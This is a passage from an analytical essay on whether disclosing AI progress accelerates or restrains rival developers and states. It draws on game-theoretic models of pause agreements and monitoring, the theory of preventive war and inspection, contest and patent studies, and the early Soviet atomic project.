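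The time a follower would need to catch up through a secret programme shrinks even if both countries comply. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months in Gan's calibration, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. After 12 months of compliance the follower would need 8.6 months, and after 24 months 5.7. The visible gap in capability stays the same, so a government that watched only the gap would think it was as safe as on the first day.

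Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks the pause and the other does not respond in time. If inspectors catch a cheat early enough for the other country to respond, that country restarts and the cheat gets 1.0. A 32 per cent chance of getting caught is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. As the time available to respond shortens, inspectors have to look harder to keep the chance of catching a cheat at 32 per cent, and neither country will spend more on them than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race.

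At Gan's baseline price, monitoring becomes too expensive when the window falls below 6.9 months, which happens at month 18.9. At half that price, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, when the pause has less time left than a country would need to cheat and the game no longer applies. At double the price, the countries never reach an agreement. This would matter for proposals such as Plan A, a five-year inspected pause proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

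The window shrinks because computing power grows, but the dates depend on inputs that Gan chose for illustration. If a country needs one month to restart its programme, the window closes in month 14.8 instead of month 18.9. If computing power doubles every three months, it closes in month 10.9. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could begin at the baseline price.

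A high risk of disaster can itself prevent early cooperation. When Gan replaces the chosen risks with those of his own takeoff scenario, in which a full-speed race between the two countries ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather tolerate a breakout than respond to it, and the follower knows this.

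The agreement deters a government that weighs averages, but a 32 per cent chance of detection would do little to reassure a defence ministry that plans for the worst, because a breakout would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. By Gan's formula, cutting the chance of success to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring on the first day, which is more than three times what either country would pay for.

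### How much the follower takes from the leader

In Gan's calibration, 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. If that were true of real AI projects, it would strongly support the argument that disclosure accelerates rivals. Halving the rate of diffusion in the calibration lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

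But Gan inferred the 81 per cent rather than measuring it. He took a lead of 4 to 8 months and a catch-up time of about 12 months from the AI Futures Project, then calculated how much diffusion would make the two consistent. In a simpler version of the calculation, a lead of 4 months implies a diffusion share of 94 per cent and a lead of 8 months implies 58 per cent. The figure also does not separate diffusion through published results from diffusion through theft, hiring or the study of released products. In the model, diffusion depends only on the size of the gap, so it is the same whether the leader announces everything or nothing. Gan acknowledges that he leaves out the effect of publishing capabilities on diffusion.

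A follower that depends on the leader is also easier to make an agreement with, because it slows down as it catches up and has less left to copy. If diffusion supplies 41 per cent of its progress and its own research supplies the rest, the initial catch-up time falls from 12 months to 7.6, and cooperation ends at month 2.5. The leader therefore has the most time to respond under the assumption that makes leaks most valuable to the follower.

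Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), comes close to reversing Bostrom's worry that open science leaves a leader without the slack to be careful, because others have copied its work. It considers an ideal form of open source in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, so none has a reason to hurry, and all of them slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In the calibrated example, three racing laboratories get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, while a common rule would stretch it to 69 months. Gan and Bostrom can both be right, since Gan's result requires every laboratory to publish everything, and one that kept back a good idea would have something to race for again.

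### Warnings that look like tactics

A leader might also disclose evidence that its technology is dangerous, hoping that rivals will slow down. Under the pacing model, this could help a great deal if the rivals believe the evidence. They have a reason to doubt it, because the leader would profit if they took fright and stopped. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that critics have already argued that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect the established companies.

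*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, examines this suspicion. In the model, two laboratories each have a private system for detecting danger, and each decides whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. Both fear losing their place in the race, so they demand very strong evidence before they act, and even a compelling warning can fail to produce a joint response. A laboratory that discloses only the evidence that makes the danger look worse undermines trust in whatever it shares.

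According to the same model, a warning is most credible when the rival is almost able to verify the evidence for itself. A leader far ahead therefore struggles to warn its rivals convincingly. They would learn the most from a warning because they have seen nothing like the danger themselves, but for the same reason they are least able to check the evidence. By the time a rival can confirm the warning, it may be only months from discovering the danger on its own.

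A disaster that everybody can see would avoid the problem of credibility, but might not slow anyone down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. In this race, a limited accident makes the players expect more harm from AI but does not change what they gain by winning, and under some beliefs about the rival it speeds up the race. The accident helps only if it is severe enough to bring in new rules, such as liability for damage or an obligation to share the winnings. In the pacing model, by contrast, greater danger makes restraint easier, largely because rival firms can keep earning profits side by side.

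### What the models take for granted

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a racing firm moves at a fixed top speed. A firm may decide to race when it learns of a rival's progress, but the news cannot help it raise money, buy chips or find a better method. The acceleration argument is that disclosure does help with these things. The models exclude that possibility, so they can show only whether visibility supports restraint.

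The omission could be important. In the worked example with a hazard of 0.15, pacing survived a lag of up to 1.8. If the disclosures that let firms watch each other also raised both firms' top speed by a tenth, a secret sprint would produce a larger lead, and the longest lag that pacing could survive would fall to about 0.85. A disclosure policy that cut the lag from 3 to 1 would then fail, although it would have succeeded at the old top speed. Fudenberg and Koh did not analyse this case, and nobody knows whether a tenth is realistic, but the example shows that a fairly small acceleration could cancel a large gain in visibility.

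The pacing model also assumes that both firms estimate the hazard correctly and so agree on it. In reality, one company might put it at 0.05 and another at 0.20. The first would race even if it could see everything, and the second, knowing this, would have little reason to hold back. Monitoring cannot settle this disagreement, and the early-warning model suggests that sharing evidence may not settle it either.

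None of these papers tests its predictions against the behaviour of actual firms or governments. The values for profit, hazard and trust are illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides his figures for how much a country values survival and control. He also treats monitoring only as an expense, leaving out the risk that a country opening its data centres to inspectors reveals where they are and how to attack them.

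## Preventive attack and the cost of being inspected

Governments weighed that risk in negotiations over battleships, missiles and nuclear programmes long before anyone proposed inspecting data centres. Political scientists have used this history to work out when a state will attack a rival that is growing stronger, and how much a state can show inspectors before it becomes easier to attack.

### Misjudged strength and real shifts in power

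War is costly for both sides, so they would do better to agree on its likely outcome in advance than to fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives two main reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to do this. First, each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has a motive to misrepresent them. Second, a state may be unable to commit to keeping the bargain later.

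Fearon illustrates the first reason with the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave his own side an even chance. The Russians refused to compromise because they thought Japan would not dare to attack. A credible disclosure of Japan's strength might have prevented the war, but a mere announcement would not have convinced the Russians, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made it less likely to win.

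The second reason explains preventive war. This example uses made-up values in Fearon's formula. Two states dispute something worth 1 a year, or 10 in total after discounting the future. One has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war today but only a 30 per cent chance from next year, because its rival is growing stronger. A war would cost it 1, so fighting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6.

If the declining state waits, the most its rival can offer this year is everything in dispute, worth 1. From next year the rival will be strong enough to demand 80 per cent, whatever it promised earlier. The 20 per cent left to the declining state from then on is worth 1.8 in total. Waiting is therefore worth at most 2.8, less than the state expects from attacking, so it attacks.

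Neither state has misjudged anything, so disclosure cannot prevent this war. If the rising state opened every laboratory and barracks to inspectors, it would only confirm the forecast. Disclosure could prevent a war if the declining state had overestimated its decline and the rival could prove it. For example, if the declining state's chance of winning would fall only to 66 per cent, the rival would demand 44 per cent next year and waiting would be worth about 6.04.

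A declining state may attack even if it does not expect to be invaded, because, in Fearon's account, it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's reasons for war to a race for AI far more capable than people, and considers the commitment problem the more dangerous. Fearon's remedy is for the rising state to give away part of its new strength, which resembles Bostrom's suggestion that AI developers own shares in one another.

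The political scientist Jack Levy argues that preventive motives are rarely enough to start a war, and Fearon thinks that in 1914 they probably just made Germany's leaders more willing to risk one. Even so, Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a reason to take commitment problems seriously. Explanations based on information often account poorly for long wars, because each side should soon learn from the fighting how strong the other is.

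A more important objection for disclosure is that power shifts by itself in Fearon's example, whereas a government chooses to build a weapon. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) describes a result by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that depends on this difference. If a rival could perfectly observe a government's decision to arm, the rival could threaten certain punishment, so the government would not arm and there would be no war. Visibility can therefore prevent a real shift in power as well as an imagined one, if it comes early enough for the threat to work.

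### Why an attacker waits

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) presents a model in which one state can invest in a nuclear weapon while another can only partly observe its progress. The observer waits to attack until the weapon seems imminent, so its estimate of the time remaining matters more than the existence of the programme.

A simple calculation, which is not from their paper, shows why waiting can be better than attacking now. Suppose the observer would lose 10 by attacking and 30 if the weapon were finished, and it treats a loss one year away as a tenth smaller. Postponing the attack for a year reduces the loss from attacking to 9 in today's terms, but risks a loss of 30 if the weapon is finished first. Waiting is better as long as that risk is below about 5 per cent, and better still if the programme might fail without any attack.

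The observer may miss a breakthrough and learn of the weapon too late, or attack a programme that was further behind than it thought. Bas and Coe prove in their appendix that no war occurs in the model once the weapon exists, because the observer offers better terms to the new nuclear state, which accepts them.

A state that is far from having a weapon can therefore gain by proving it. A state that is close to having one invites an attack if it reveals this, so it would be safer to keep quiet until the weapon is finished and then announce it immediately. It is less clear what finishing would mean in AI. A nuclear test is hard to mistake, but a developer can keep improving a model after releasing it, and a rival might still see a chance to stop the next one by sabotage.

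A state close to acquiring nuclear weapons can also receive a generous offer to stop. In a later paper, Bas and Coe found that states are most likely to agree to end a nuclear programme either early, when it is rudimentary, or late, when the other side believes it is near success. A late agreement has to give the state more, and the threat of immediate attack backs it up. A state that expects such an offer will turn down an early one and keep building. Revealing rapid progress could therefore be a way to bargain, though a very risky one if the observer would rather attack than make concessions.

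### American plans against China's bomb

The United States considered preventive action against China in the early 1960s, as some Americans had urged against the Soviet Union after 1949. According to the National Security Archive's (2001) summary of *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000), President John F. Kennedy and his top advisers considered bombing China's nuclear sites and sending covert paramilitary forces against them. Kennedy's aides and Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officials also discussed preventive action with senior Taiwanese officials.

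The United States did not attack China before or after China's first nuclear test on 16 October 1964. US planning for an attack fits Bas and Coe's model because it came in the last years before the test. The lack of an attack fits less well, because the approaching test should have given Washington its strongest reason to act.

American officials may have held back because they did not expect the bomb to change much. State Department planners advised that "present policies require no change", according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). They thought the United States would still face mostly border wars and Chinese support for revolutionaries, and would keep its large military advantage even if China built intercontinental missiles. According to a later National Security Archive posting, the department's major study of October 1963 described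 the bomb's direct military value to China as deterring attack on its territory. In terms of Fearon's model, the planners expected only a small shift in power, so waiting was better than fighting.

Secretary of State Dean Rusk received the planners' advice favourably, but it may not have prevented a war, since officials who already disliked the idea of an attack would have welcomed a reason not to make one. The case also does not directly test deliberate disclosure, because Washington relied heavily on its own intelligence to follow the programme. It does suggest that a rival's reaction depends on what it thinks a capability will let the leader do, as well as when the capability will arrive.

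The test itself seems less likely to have ended the opportunity for attack, because one successful explosion did not give China an arsenal that could survive an American strike. If Washington had expected the bomb to transform the balance of power, it would still have had a reason to attack in November 1964.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

A state that is not building a weapon could try to prove it by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman explain why this is so rare. In their model, one state can arm in secret, and the other can respond by attacking or by arming itself. The two states can agree that the first will not arm in exchange for better terms, but only if the first state would be likely enough to be caught cheating.

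The faster a secret programme could succeed, the higher the chance of detection has to be. In a made-up example, the discount factor is 0.9, the deal yields a joint gain of 2, successful cheating yields a gain of 4 and each attempt has a cost of 0.05. Coe and Vaynman's formula then requires about an 8 per cent chance of detection per period if the programme has a 10 per cent chance of success, and about 22 per cent if it has a 20 per cent chance.

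The inspecting state can also use its access to learn where to bomb, whom to recruit and how weak the other side's forces are. If it learns enough, it would gain more by attacking than by keeping the agreement, so the other state cannot safely allow that much access. If inspectors need a 70 per cent chance of catching a cheat, and any access that gives them more than a 50 per cent chance leaves the inspected state too exposed, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman find that if there were no such trade-off between transparency and security, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting the weapon.

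Their main example of a failed deal is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but the United States could not confirm this from outside. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the war, and inspectors discovered other concealed work only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. To be sure the programmes had ended, the inspectors needed access to presidential palaces and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the weapons work.

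Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office handled his personal security. Meanwhile the United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. High-level American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

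Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off, which is probably too confident. Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so a truthful account of its intentions would have confirmed American fears. Inspectors would have had to stay permanently. Saddam may also have doubted that revealing anything would get Washington to lift the sanctions, which would have given him little reason to cooperate even if inspections had been safe.

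Debs and Monteiro raise a different objection, that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had stopped its weapons programs. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, proved this at modest cost. But the group worked under a military occupation, after Saddam's government had fallen, and a government that hopes to survive cannot offer inspectors the same freedom.

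Inspection does not guarantee safety from attack either. The introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* notes that a good number of the nuclear programmes that states targeted were under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. This does not show that the inspections helped the attackers, because safeguards also cover many civilian programmes that nobody attacks.

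Inspectors can sometimes learn what they need without learning much else. In talks with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then concluded it could not safely accept them itself. It later proposed intrusive inspections at a single missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the technical details of other missiles. Coe and Vaynman credit these narrower inspections and a Soviet reassessment of the risks with making the treaty possible.

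An independent inspector that reported only whether a state had complied could avoid the trade-off. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic followed a similar principle. But the inspection teams in Iraq were infiltrated, so a government would want strong evidence that the inspector's other findings would not reach its enemies.

### When a third party reveals a programme

Sometimes one state discloses another's programme. Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that publicising one state's violation of nuclear rules can lead others to violate them. A government that learns many states are cheating expects less disgrace if it cheats too. It may also want a bomb for protection if the cheat is a neighbour or an enemy.

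Declassified documents suggest that American leaders understood this danger. They concealed a state's violations when they believed that its nuclear progress was irreversible and would prompt others to follow. Otherwise they shared what they knew, to organise punishment and reassure other states.

The usual argument for publicity is that states find it easier to obey a rule if they know they will hear about anyone who breaks it. Carnegie and Carson agree that this is often true, and warn that too much concealment can undermine confidence in enforcement. Their evidence, which is about American decisions, supports the acceleration argument by showing that well-informed officials feared disclosure would lead other states to seek a bomb. This is weaker support than evidence of how often disclosure had that effect.

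### Which capabilities states reveal

A state with a secret military advantage faces a related choice. It cannot impress an adversary with a capability the adversary does not know about, but revealing the capability may help the adversary counter it. Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and if the adversary might be unable to counter it. Japan's 1904 war plan fit neither condition well, since it relied on attacking first and Russia could have prepared for the attack.

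An adversary that cannot counter a capability may still be able to copy it. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss this risk of technological diffusion in *Correspondence*, an exchange about Green and Long's article. A government might disclose a capability after correctly judging that doing so would not weaken its war plans, and still speed up an arms race.

If Green and Long are right, rivals also have a reason to distrust reassurance. If states mostly reveal the capabilities they can expose without losing much, a rival may assume that the leader is keeping something more dangerous secret.

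## Contests, patents and simulation games

Governments seldom reveal a secret weapon, and when they do, so much else is going on that nobody can say how a rival would have behaved had it known less. Contests and patents involve much lower stakes than an arms race, but they let researchers measure the response to disclosure through cleaner comparisons. A contest organiser can show the scores to some entrants and hide them from others, and a change in patent law can make thousands of inventions public earlier.

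### Leaderboards in prediction contests

Kaggle is an online platform where teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset, for example by identifying species of plankton from images. A team can submit many times, and a public leaderboard shows every team's score in real time. Kaggle calculates these scores from part of the test data and uses the rest to pick the winner. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.99, so teams know fairly accurately where they stand.

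Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, studied 57 Kaggle contests with prizes of $1,000 to $500,000 and an average of 894 teams. All 57 had a leaderboard, so they could not compare contests with and without one and built a model instead. In the model, a team that finishes a submission weighs the cost of another against the chance that it will help the team win, and quits for good if the cost is too high. Lemus and Marshall estimated costs and abilities separately for each contest, then calculated what teams would have done if they could see only their own scores.

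Hiding the leaderboard reduced submissions by about 21 per cent on average and the best score by 1.7 per cent. The loss came mainly from the stronger teams. A strong team that sees only its own good score may think it has done enough and stop, whereas seeing the leaderboard would have led it to keep going. Weaker teams seemed to submit more when they could not see how far behind they were, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. In about a fifth of the contests, the leaderboard lowered the best score.

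The contest records also show that after someone sharply raised the top score, submissions fell by about 2 per cent overall, while teams that eventually finished in the top ten made about 5 per cent more. The increase is only limited evidence that strong teams respond to a challenge, because working harder at that point, for any reason, also made a team more likely to finish in the top ten.

Lemus and Marshall also ran an experiment that did not depend on their model. They randomly assigned 220 students to 44 five-person contests and gave half of the contests a leaderboard. Students in each contest had ten days to solve a simple prediction problem for a $50 gift card. Contests with a leaderboard received about 39 submissions on average, against about 8 for the others, and their best scores were higher.

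The other contests gave students no feedback, however, so those students presumably could not see even their own scores. Somebody who cannot tell whether a change has improved their predictions has little reason to submit another. Some of the fivefold difference may therefore come from students seeing their own scores. Every team in the model sees its own scores, so the model's 21 per cent figure is probably the better guide to the effect of a rival disclosing its progress.

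In the model, leaderboards increased effort most when submissions were expensive relative to the prize and when strong teams' scores varied widely, so the lead changed often. An AI developer spends far more on each attempt than a Kaggle team does, but it also hopes for a far larger prize, so it is hard to say whether its costs are high relative to that prize.

### Deadlines and lucky breaks

In a laboratory contest with a short deadline, showing players the leading score reduced their effort. Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022), in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, had 96 students at Purdue University compete in pairs for $10. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay $1 for a random draw that represented the quality of a new invention, and the player with the best draw at the end won. Each student played eight contests in which they could see only their own best draw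 and eight in which they could also see the leading score. Pairs averaged 8.50 draws when the leading score was hidden and 7.54 when it was visible. The winning draw was also better, on average, when the score was hidden.

Visible scores discourage players when little time is left. In the last round, a $1 draw has a 10 per cent chance of beating a leading score of 18.4, so its expected value equals its cost. If the leading score is any higher, a player who can see it should stop, while a player who cannot may keep buying draws. The same lead is less discouraging with several rounds to go. Hudja and colleagues calculate that in a long enough contest, a visible leading score would produce more draws than a hidden one, reversing their prediction.

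The table gives the share of players who paid for another draw when the leading score was visible.

| Round | Leader, top score 15 or less | Follower, top score 15 or less | Leader, top score above 15 | Follower, top score above 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 70% | 15% | 56% |
| 6 | 21% | 48% | 4% | 37% |
| 10 | 20% | 63% | 6% | 39% |

Players who knew they were ahead mostly stopped, while many who were behind kept trying, some even when the odds were poor. In the last round, 39 per cent of followers paid to try to beat a score above 15, although the theory predicted only 21 per cent.

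Other experiments have produced conflicting results about who tries hardest. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) found that players invested most when tied, less when ahead and least when behind, which fits the theory that laggards become discouraged. Players in that race accumulated knowledge until they reached a target, whereas in the Purdue contest one lucky draw could put a follower ahead. That difference probably explains much of the conflict. If AI progress depends mainly on accumulating computing power and experience, a distant rival that learns the size of the gap may well slow down. If a single new method could put that rival ahead, it has more reason to continue.

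Individuals and teams may also respond differently to learning whether they are ahead or behind. In the best-of-three tournaments of *"Success breeds success" or "Pride goes before a fall"?*, individuals who learned that they had won the first contest did worse in the next, and those who had lost did better. Teams performed about the same whether they had won or lost. AI laboratories are large teams, so results from individual students may exaggerate how much a laboratory would respond to news of its position.

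### Learning about rivals and learning what works

Contest entrants can learn from feedback how they compare with their rivals and how to improve. In *Performance Feedback in Competitive Product Development*, Gross (2017) separated these two effects using 4,294 contests on a website where businesses offer a few hundred dollars for a logo. A typical contest attracted about 35 freelance designers and 115 designs. During a contest, the business can rate designs from one to five stars, and competitors can see the spread of ratings.

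Among designers whose first rating was one star, 69.5 per cent submitted nothing more, whereas 61.2 per cent of those who began with four or five stars submitted at least one more design. But highly rated rivals led even good designers to quit. Designers were least likely to quit when they had about an even chance of winning, and most likely when they were almost certain to win or lose.

Ratings also helped the designers who stayed. When a designer's first attempt was worth one star, the second was better 51 per cent of the time if the designer had seen the rating before submitting it, and 26 per cent of the time if not.

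To weigh these effects, Gross estimated each designer's cost of making a design and simulated contests between three designers. Compared with no ratings, public ratings of every design reduced the number of designs by about 10 per cent but multiplied the number of five-star designs by about 5.5. When the simulated designers could use ratings only to decide whether to continue, not to improve their work, the number of five-star designs rose by just 15 per cent. Private ratings, which let designers see their own results but not their rivals', produced more designs than public ones and slightly more five-star designs.

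Almost all of the benefit therefore came from learning what the client liked, while being able to see rivals' ratings slightly reduced output. But each simulated contest had only three designers, so there were few to drive away, and the simulations may understate how much a crowded field discourages people.

An AI laboratory already learns from its own tests how good its models are, so news of a rival's progress mainly adds a comparison between the two. In the logo contests, comparison with rivals had the weaker effect. A disclosure could still work like a client's rating if rivals could learn from it which kind of research is productive, as they could in outline from METR's report on Anthropic.

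### Falling behind and making mistakes

Counting attempts can miss a decline in their quality. For *Feedback and Incentives* (2009), Eriksson, Poulsen and Villeval had 208 students in Lyon add up sets of four two-digit numbers for 20 minutes. The students worked in pairs, and in the tournament version the winner of each pair received €17 and the loser nothing. Some students could see their partner's score throughout, some saw it once at half-time, and some only at the end.

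Losers who could follow the score throughout got 20.4 per cent of their answers wrong, compared with 12.5 per cent for losers who could not see it. They also submitted slightly fewer answers, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Almost none of them gave up, even though every desk had a newspaper they could read instead. The students in front did not slacken either, unlike the leaders in the Purdue experiment. The average gap between winner and loser doubled, from about 15 correct answers to 30, mainly because the losers made more mistakes.

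The race models in this field assume that a laggard cuts corners deliberately, to improve its chance of winning. In Lyon, however, Eriksson and colleagues also paid some students a fixed amount for each correct answer, so that overtaking their partner earned them nothing. The error rate of the lower scorers in this group still rose from 12.5 to 18.9 per cent when they could see the score. Stress or distraction seems a better explanation for this rise than a calculated gamble.

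Making addition errors is very different from skipping a safety test, and a company has reviewers who can catch mistakes. Still, the result is consistent with Fernández Domingos and Han's tentative finding about people who fell behind in a simulated AI race. A disclosure might make a trailing laboratory less careful without making it faster.

### Publishing patents sooner

A patent reveals much more than a feasibility signal or a score because it describes how an invention works. Patent studies are therefore most relevant to what happens when a leader reveals its methods, the kind of openness that worried Bostrom most.

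The American patent office used to publish patents only when it granted them. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 made publication 18 months after filing the default for applications filed from 29 November 2000. Baruffaldi and Simeth also studied this change in *Patents and knowledge diffusion*. The law gave researchers an unusually good test because it changed the date when rivals could read about an invention, but not the invention.

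*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) compares American patents that a US law made public about a year and a half sooner with "twin" European patents that the law did not cover. A general change in the pace of research should have affected both groups. After the law took effect, the American patents received more citations from later patents, and received them faster. Patent examiners also add citations, so a citation does not prove that the later inventor learned from the earlier patent, but the pattern is what one would expect if methods were spreading more quickly.

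In the working-paper version of their study, Hegde and colleagues also report that companies exposed to longer delays in patent grants raised their investment in research and development (R&D) after the law, by 4 per cent for each standard deviation of extra delay. Those companies had the most to gain from earlier publication, because their rivals' inventions would otherwise have stayed secret longest. Of the evidence from contests and patents, this comes closest to showing established companies adding resources after a disclosure, as the acceleration argument requires.

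The law also published the companies' own inventions sooner, which may have given them another reason to invest. Hegde and Luo (2018), in *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*, found that biomedical licensing deals came about ten months earlier after the change, many of them soon after the 18-month publication date. A company that expects to license its inventions sooner has more reason to make them. Licensing also lets a rival pay to use what the leader has already built instead of racing.

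Earlier publication also seems to have reduced duplicated work. After the law, highly similar patents overlapped less, patents in distant but related areas overlapped more, and applicants abandoned fewer applications. Companies apparently learned sooner that someone else had already solved a problem, and moved on to related ones.

AI developers might not move on in the same way. A patent lets its owner stop others from using the invention, so repeating the work is often pointless. A laboratory that announces a capability without patenting the method gets no such protection, and a rival that can reproduce the result has good reason to try. The reduction in duplicated work is therefore less likely to carry over to AI than the faster spread of methods, an effect that might even be stronger where nobody owns the methods.

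Even under the faster rule, a patent application was 18 months old when rivals first read it. The news in METR's report on Anthropic was only months old, but the report contained almost none of a patent's detail. The patent results do not show how a rival would respond to a recent result disclosed without its method.

*Patent publication and innovation*, the Centre for Economic Policy Research's summary of the research, cites the findings as a reason to challenge an American bill that would restrict publication before a patent is granted. Faster follow-on work is a benefit if the aim is more innovation, but someone who fears a race to build dangerous AI could accept the same estimates and consider the faster work a harm.

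### Strategy games

In strategy games about AI, such as Intelligence Rising, which Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues discussed in 2024, participants play companies and governments. Unlike a logo designer or a student adding numbers in a contest, a player may be able to spy on a rival, sign an agreement with it or sabotage its work. These games can therefore reveal reactions that a contest rules out, which may be useful to people who plan for real crises.

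The cause of a reaction is much harder to identify in a simulation game. The designers decide how fast research advances, how much spying reveals and what happens to a player who neglects safety, so the players' choices partly reflect the designers' beliefs about AI races. The players may also have volunteered because they already had strong views on the subject. A team that sabotages its rival after learning about a breakthrough might have done so without the news, and there is usually no comparison group playing the same scenario with the breakthrough hidden.

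An organiser could solve part of this problem by running one scenario many times and choosing at random which teams can see their rivals' progress, as Lemus and Marshall did with their student contests. This would be a rare chance to test whether seeing that progress reassures teams, provided the players were really tempted to attack first. But players are in no physical danger when they order an attack, so they may be bolder than a minister would be.

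### What carries over to AI developers and states

Rivals close to the leader are most likely to speed up when they can see its progress. In the contests, people who were nearly level kept working, and many who were far behind gave up. A second-placed AI company would probably respond more strongly to a disclosure than one several places back. A government's response is harder to predict from the contests, because it may consider a foreign lead too dangerous to accept and keep going when a contest entrant would quit.

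A visible leader is less likely to discourage rivals in AI because AI development has no deadline. Kaggle and the Purdue experimenters announced when their contests would end, so entrants knew when it was too late to catch up. In the Purdue model, a longer contest makes a visible leader less discouraging. A company that expects one developer to gain a permanent advantage within a year might still behave as if there were a deadline.

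Contest entrants also trust the scores, because the platform calculates them, and have few other ways to find out how their rivals are doing. A laboratory usually has less trust in the figures a rival AI company publishes about itself, and more ways to learn about that company's progress, so an ordinary announcement would probably have a smaller effect than a leaderboard.

The contest and patent studies provide little evidence about reassurance. The closest is that the Purdue leaders mostly stopped paying for draws once they could see that they were ahead. By analogy, a leading AI project might slow down if a weaker rival proved how far behind it was, although the winning students in Lyon did not ease off. The leaders in both studies were competing for a prize of a few dollars or euros. They did not have to consider whether a rival might attack, so they had no reason to plan for the worst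 case.

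## The atomic bomb, 1942 to 1950

Fear of a German bomb drove both the British project and the larger American one, the Manhattan Project, which Britain joined in 1943. The Americans kept the work secret mainly to prevent Germany from finding out, according to Alex Wellerstein's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013). The Soviet Union, their ally against Germany, found out anyway, partly because of the secrecy.

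### A silence that gave the project away

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. No American physicist responded to their paper. Their colleague Igor Golovin, quoted by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books, later said that this silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

By 1942 Flerov was serving in the air force and reading physics in his spare time. He noticed that foreign journals had stopped publishing on uranium, and concluded that other countries had made the subject secret because they were working on a bomb, according to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*. The American magazine TIME reported the censorship, adding that *The Physical Review* had so little to print that it now came out once a month instead of twice.

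Flerov wrote to Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who would soon direct the Soviet project, enclosing calculations and a sketch of an experimental bomb. When Kurchatov did not reply, Flerov wrote to Stalin. He warned that once the West had a bomb, there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work at home. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter.

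On 28 September 1942 the Soviet State Defence Committee ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume research on uranium and asked for a report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible (*Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence*, 1942, translated in the Wilson Center Digital Archive). Flerov's campaign may have contributed to the order. But Soviet intelligence had known of British and American interest in a bomb since September 1941, according to a history on the website of OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, so the order might well have come without him.

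Flerov could learn something from the silence only because physicists had published freely before the war. He could infer that somebody was trying to build a bomb, but not that building one was possible.

### Stolen designs that Moscow doubted

Spies supplied far more than Flerov could infer. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team, began work at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, in 1944. He gave the Soviets a sketch of the bomb with its important dimensions and key information on implosion, which uses conventional explosives to compress nuclear material until it detonates. These details come from Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of a book by the historian David Holloway. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had a security force that listened to telephone calls and read letters. It caught no spies at Los Alamos, as Wellerstein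 (2015) observes in *Why spy?*.

But Stalin did not hurry. His secret police chief, Lavrentii Beria, suspected that the enemy had planted the reports to trick the Soviet Union into spending heavily on work with no future. In a letter held by the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Kurchatov wrote to Beria of the "colossal development" of the work abroad and pleaded for more support. Soviet leaders still felt no urgency when Fuchs reported that the Americans planned to test a bomb in July 1945 and to use it against Japan if the test succeeded.

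A rival can therefore have the leader's methods and still not speed up. Kurchatov believed the stolen papers, but he could not order factories to be built, and the men who could were suspicious of the papers.

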